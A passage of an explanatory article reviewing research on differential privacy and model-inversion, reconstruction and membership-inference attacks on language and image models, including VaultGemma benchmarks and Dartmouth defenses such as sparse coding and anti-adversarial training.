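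VaultGemma is clearly weaker. Sinha and colleagues compare it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues added a test of factual accuracy. They asked each model to write encyclopedia articles on 124 AI topics and 231 science topics, then had another language model split the articles into claims and check them against Wikipedia.

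| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | – | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | – | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | – | 6.0 |
| Claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |

It's hard to say how much of the gap is due to privacy, because Gemma 3 1B is the same size as VaultGemma but trained on different data, while Gemma 2 2B trained on the same data mixture but has about twice as many parameters. The comparison with GPT-2 on science is more worrying. VaultGemma did no better, even though it had probably trained on the Wikipedia articles used, which were written after GPT-2's release. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about whether a source supported a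 claim, so small differences in these scores don't mean much.

Ramesh and colleagues were better able to isolate the effect of privacy by fine-tuning GPT-J 6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics, the model's accuracy was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With differentially private fine-tuning, it was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the model seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics. Privacy reduced accuracy less on science, where the model already knew more.

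Researchers also tried to teach GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, even 60 times wasn't enough. This was a small experiment, and a model trained on trillions of tokens can probably learn more at the same ε. But DP-SGD treats rare public facts the same way as private ones, so some loss of rare knowledge is unavoidable.

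No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared in 2026. Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page lists none among its posts from November 2025 to October 2026.

### Small datasets

Maciazek and Allison argue that differential privacy becomes impractical when a developer has very little data. They took large image classifiers, replaced the last layer and trained only the new part on 10 to 40 images. Their attacker has the model's parameters and knows the training procedure and the kind of images used, but has none of the training images. The attacker uses 2.56 million shadow models to train a network that reconstructs a training image from a classifier's parameters.

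With ten training images, the attack produced a close match to one of them in 22% to 43% of cases, at a threshold where coincidental matches occur 1% of the time. Stopping the attack with DP-SGD lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. With 40 training images, the drop was slightly over 10 points.

The guarantee held here. When a model learns from ten images, each one is a tenth of its data, and a procedure that barely depends on any single image can't learn much from the ten. A hospital with ten scans of a rare disease may have to choose between a private model and a useful one. With 40 images the choice is less clear, because the attack succeeded only about 5% of the time even without a defense. Ten points of accuracy is a lot to give up to stop that attack, though the hospital would also gain some protection against better ones.

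### A poisoned training set

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It studies an attacker who tampers with training so that a model memorizes someone else's secret, in this case a nine-digit number. DP-SGD stopped the model from writing out the number. The researchers then had the attacker rank candidate numbers by querying the model, and concluded that this gets around differential privacy.

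Their results don't support such a broad conclusion. The secret ranked first only at two very low noise levels, for which they list ε as infinite, meaning no guarantee. At ε = 10, the strictest setting they tested, it was in the top 100 but not the top 50. They don't state δ, what counts as a record or how many candidates they ranked. If the secret were equally likely to be any nine-digit number and appeared in only one record, ε = 10 would limit the chance of finding it in a list of 100 to about 0.2%, plus δ. The secret also scored below the average of the decoys, which suggests the attacker was ranking a fairly short list.

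The guarantee also holds under poisoning, because the inequality applies whatever the other records contain, including records an attacker planted. The experiment is better evidence of how much the noise harms performance. With so little noise that ε was infinite, the model's error on new text was 0.71, close to the 0.68 it had without poisoning. At ε = 10 the error was 4.81, so a developer who reduced the noise until this model worked well would have had no guarantee left.

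## Defenses without a guarantee, and the Dartmouth work on reconstruction

A developer who can't accept the drawbacks of DP-SGD can still try to make the known attacks fail. Dibbo, Breuer and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures*, a paper from the Dartmouth lab that OpenAI funded. They argue that DP-SGD slows training and lowers accuracy, and that its guarantees are "impractically weak" against model inversion. They prefer to test defenses against attackers far better equipped than real ones, for example with real training images and the raw outputs of the model's internal layers. They reason that if those attackers fail, weaker ones will probably fail too.

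Face recognition supports their complaint about guarantees. One common test set has about 30 photos of each of 1,000 celebrities, so a guarantee for each photo does little to protect the person. A guarantee for each person would defeat the model's purpose, because a model can't recognize someone whose photos barely affect it. Still, the earlier reconstruction experiments with DP-SGD showed that a weak guarantee doesn't imply weak protection in practice.

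### Sparse coding

An ordinary network passes a detailed description of each image from layer to layer, and Dibbo and colleagues blame this detail for the leak. They add layers that describe their input using only a few features from a large dictionary of visual patterns. For an input X, such a layer computes the description R that minimizes

½‖X − R ⊛ Ω‖² + λ‖R‖₁.

Ω is the dictionary, R records how strongly each pattern appears at each position, and R ⊛ Ω is the image rebuilt from those patterns. The first term measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original. The second adds up the strengths in R and multiplies the sum by λ, so it grows with every pattern the layer uses. Suppose λ is 0.5 and recording a faint scar on a patient's cheek takes a pattern of strength 0.1, which adds 0.05 to the second term. If including the scar reduces the first term by only 0.02, the layer leaves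 it out.

The network alternates these layers with ordinary ones to keep later layers from relearning the detail that the first one removed. Dibbo and colleagues conclude that even a perfect attacker could recover only a simplified image.

They compared this design with DP-SGD and several cheaper defenses, including a penalty on the information a model's outputs share with its inputs. The table shows results for one attack, which searches an image generator for pictures the model assigns to the target label. Structural similarity compares a reconstruction with the real image and equals 1 if they are identical, so lower numbers mean better protection.

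| Defense | Faces: similarity | Faces: accuracy | Medical images: similarity | Medical images: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.718 | 77.9% | 0.396 | 99.8% |
| DP-SGD | 0.556 | 62.1% | 0.337 | 82.3% |
| Information penalty | 0.527 | 74.2% | 0.322 | 93.7% |
| Sparse coding (λ = 0.5) | 0.440 | 72.3% | 0.055 | 88.1% |

On faces, sparse coding protected better than DP-SGD and was ten percentage points more accurate, but its advantage in protection depended on the attack. When the attacker had real training images and the outputs of the last hidden layer, similarity on faces was 0.262 with no defense, 0.004 with DP-SGD and 0.001 with sparse coding. By this measure both defenses worked, and they differed mainly in accuracy, which was 74.1% with sparse coding and 66.4% with DP-SGD.

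On medical images, sparse coding raised the error rate from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 8. That falls well short of the goal OpenAI had described for the lab. Tuning might recover some of the lost accuracy. In a different experiment on the same images, Dibbo and colleagues raised accuracy from 94.6% to 97% by using larger filters.

### Three experiments on memorization

Two years later, the lab challenged the theory behind its own design. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) argue against the explanation that sparse coding and several other defenses work by making a model depend less on its training data.

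The main tests used large face classifiers trained on photos of 530 celebrities. The attacker has the classifier's parameters and a generator trained on photos of other people to produce realistic faces. The attack adjusts the generator's input until the classifier gives a high confidence score that the face belongs to the target. The attack counts as successful if a second classifier also identifies the person in the resulting image as the target.

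Torp and colleagues measured how strongly the network's internal layers depend on the training images, using a statistic called HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion). A defense that uses private photos to train only the later layers cut the attack's success rate from 88.2% to 19.0%, but HSIC barely changed. Another defense, BiDO, penalizes HSIC during training, yet HSIC was slightly higher than with no defense. They then retuned BiDO until HSIC fell from about 74 to below 10 at three of the four points where they measured it. The attack still succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 78.0% against the original BiDO.

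This is better evidence against HSIC than against the theory. HSIC was still about 72 at the fourth point, near the end of the network. Later layers can't contain more information about an image than the layers that feed them, so a statistic that rises from 9 to 72 through the network is a poor measure of information.

In another experiment, Torp and colleagues shuffled the names attached to the training photos, so a network could learn them only by memorizing. The network correctly named 99.6% of its training photos but only 0.1% of new ones. The reconstruction attack failed against this network. The average distance between a reconstruction and the nearest real photo was 1.249, compared with 0.768 for a normal network, where a larger distance means the images are less alike.

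But shuffling also removes the common face that this attack would recover, because the photos now labeled "Jane" show many different people. The network still offers little privacy, since someone with a photo and its shuffled label could test whether the photo was used in training by checking whether the network produces that label. This test would flag 99.6% of the training photos and about 0.1% of others.

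In one experiment, the researchers deleted 97.8% of the pixels, the same ones in every photo, before training the network. It still recognized 91.0% of new photos, and the attack succeeded 59.2% of the time. The same attack succeeded 63.4% of the time against an ordinary network of similar accuracy (91.7%), whose training the researchers had stopped early. A stronger attack succeeded 86.0% of the time against the first network and 88.6% against the second.

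The network never received the deleted pixels, so the attacker can't have recovered them from it. The photos were 224 pixels on each side, so about 1,100 pixels remained, as many as in a 33-by-33 thumbnail. The researchers had used an algorithm to pick the pixels most useful for telling people apart. Those pixels are evidently enough to identify a face, and the generator fills in the rest from what faces usually look like.

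This casts doubt on the case for sparse coding, which depends on a simplified image protecting the person in it. However, Torp and colleagues considered sparse coding impractical for high-resolution images and did not retest it, so it is unknown whether it would resist their attacks.

They also conclude that some theoretical guarantees, those based on Fisher information and similar quantities, are too optimistic. These bounds limit how precisely an attacker can estimate the training data if the estimates are unbiased, or right on average, and they imply that the deleted pixels are perfectly protected. But an attacker with a face generator makes biased estimates, because the generator pulls every guess toward a realistic face. Differential privacy doesn't assume unbiased estimates, so the experiment doesn't weaken its guarantee. Torp and colleagues tested seven defenses, but not DP-SGD.

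### Features that people can't see

Torp and colleagues' own explanation draws on research into adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that these alterations work because classifiers rely partly on "non-robust features", which are patterns that help to classify new images but that people can't see and tiny changes can disrupt.

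A classifier might recognize Jane by the shape of her nose or by some faint texture in her photos. If it relies on her nose, an attacker who searches for the most convincing "Jane" will get a face with that nose. If it relies on the texture, the attacker may get a stranger's face with the right texture.

To test this idea, the researchers compared 18 classifiers, some undefended and the rest with defenses that supposedly reduce dependence on the data. They measured each classifier's robust accuracy, meaning how often it still gave the right answer when an attacker could make tiny changes to the image. Robust accuracy at three sizes of change, together with ordinary accuracy, predicted the success of model inversion with an R² of about 0.93 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Less robust classifiers leaked less, and ordinary accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction.

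Eighteen classifiers are not many for a formula with four predictors. The fit was also weaker for a stronger inversion attack, with an R² of 0.63 or 0.84 depending on the type of regression. As Torp and colleagues had expected, the pattern didn't hold for defenses that obstruct the attacker's search.

Because a correlation can have other causes, they designed a training method that deliberately increases a network's reliance on non-robust features. Anti-adversarial training minimizes the average, over the training photos, of

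L(θ, x, y) + λ · min_δ L(θ, x + δ, y′), with y′ ≠ y.

Here L is the error of a network with parameters θ, x is a photo, y is the correct name and y′ is another name picked at random. The change δ must be too small to see, and λ now sets how much the second term counts. Suppose the photo shows Jane and the other name is Maria. The method finds the δ that pushes the network most strongly toward "Maria", then trains the network to label the original photo "Jane" and the altered one "Maria". Both photos look like Jane to a person, so the network can give both answers only by using patterns that people can't see. Ordinary adversarial training instead teaches the network to answer "Jane" for both photos.

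Torp and colleagues trained ten networks, using the new method on five chosen at random. The attack succeeded 84% of the time against the ordinary networks and 6.5% against the treated ones. In the main comparison, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 93.9%. This was much closer to the goal OpenAI had described than sparse coding came on medical images. The method probably takes considerably longer than ordinary training, because finding δ adds three to five rounds of calculation to each step. Training was also often unstable, with occasional sharp drops in accuracy.

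The main drawback is weakness to adversarial examples. When an attacker could change each pixel by about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, the undefended network still got 89.9% of photos right and the treated network got none. At a hospital's check-in desk, someone might use this weakness to pass as another patient. But the undefended network also got every photo wrong when the attacker could change pixels by eight brightness steps, which is still hard to notice. A hospital that would otherwise have done nothing about adversarial examples therefore loses fairly little by using this defense, but one that needs protection against them faces a conflict, because the usual remedy is the opposite of this defense.

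### A stored photo or a likeness

Model inversion recovers a likeness, so it can succeed even if the network hasn't memorized any photos. Any network that recognizes Jane in new photos has learned what she looks like, and her appearance can itself be private.

This makes the three experiments less paradoxical. Memorizing individual photos is different from learning a face, so a defense can reduce one without affecting the other. Reducing dependence on the data can still protect people, since a network that didn't depend on Jane's photos at all couldn't reveal her face. The results have little bearing on training data extraction or membership inference, where the private information is in the individual record. Torp and colleagues limit their claims to high-resolution image classifiers and leave open whether language models show a similar tradeoff.

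Some defenses against membership inference also come without a guarantee. Fang and Kim (2026) describe one in *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights*. They found that a small fraction of a network's parameters causes the leak, but that most of these also matter for performance, so they reset only those parameters and fine-tune the network. According to NC State's *New Approach Finds Privacy Vulnerability and Performance Are Intertwined*, this balanced privacy and performance better than four other techniques in tests against two attacks.

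The success rates for model inversion are probably overstated, because the second classifier, which judges the reconstructions, was trained on the same private photos as the first and can make the same errors. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) collected reconstructions that did not look like the target and tested them on a classifier of this kind. It identified 89% of them as the target, compared with 0.9% of photos of random strangers. Ho, Koh and colleagues used the same attack, celebrity photos and type of classifier as Torp and colleagues' main tests.

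This makes the ten-network trial harder to interpret, because anti-adversarial training changes the invisible features that the two classifiers may share. Part of the fall from 84% to 6.5% could reflect fewer false matches rather than fewer recognizable faces. But this is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because the distance between reconstructions and real faces, measured with a separate face-comparison network, also rose from 0.79 to 1.22, almost as high as for the network with shuffled names.

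Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that researchers don't agree on how to define data reconstruction or measure its quality. The Dartmouth lab measured similarity to real images in 2024 and recognizable identity in 2026, so its published figures can't show which of its two defenses protects people better.

### An attack designed for the defense

Torp and colleagues tested anti-adversarial training against three existing attacks, with the settings their inventors used. The results varied widely among the three. On the set of 1,000 celebrities, switching to a stronger attack raised the success rate against the new defense from 4.9% to 18.8% for one type of network and from 8.6% to 38.9% for another.

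Another defense in the same tests makes the network overconfident, which gives the attacker's search less guidance. On a small network trained on the 530 celebrities, it reduced one attack's success rate from 90.1% to 64.9%, but the stronger attack still succeeded 93.2% of the time.

An attacker who knew about anti-adversarial training might do much better than these general-purpose attacks. The training objective still includes the ordinary error term, because Torp and colleagues couldn't reach competitive accuracy with non-robust features alone, so the network probably still encodes some visible features of each face. An attacker could try to isolate them by adding random noise to many copies of each candidate face and averaging the network's outputs, since noise should mask the faint patterns before the visible ones. Torp and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could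 test this attack fairly easily.
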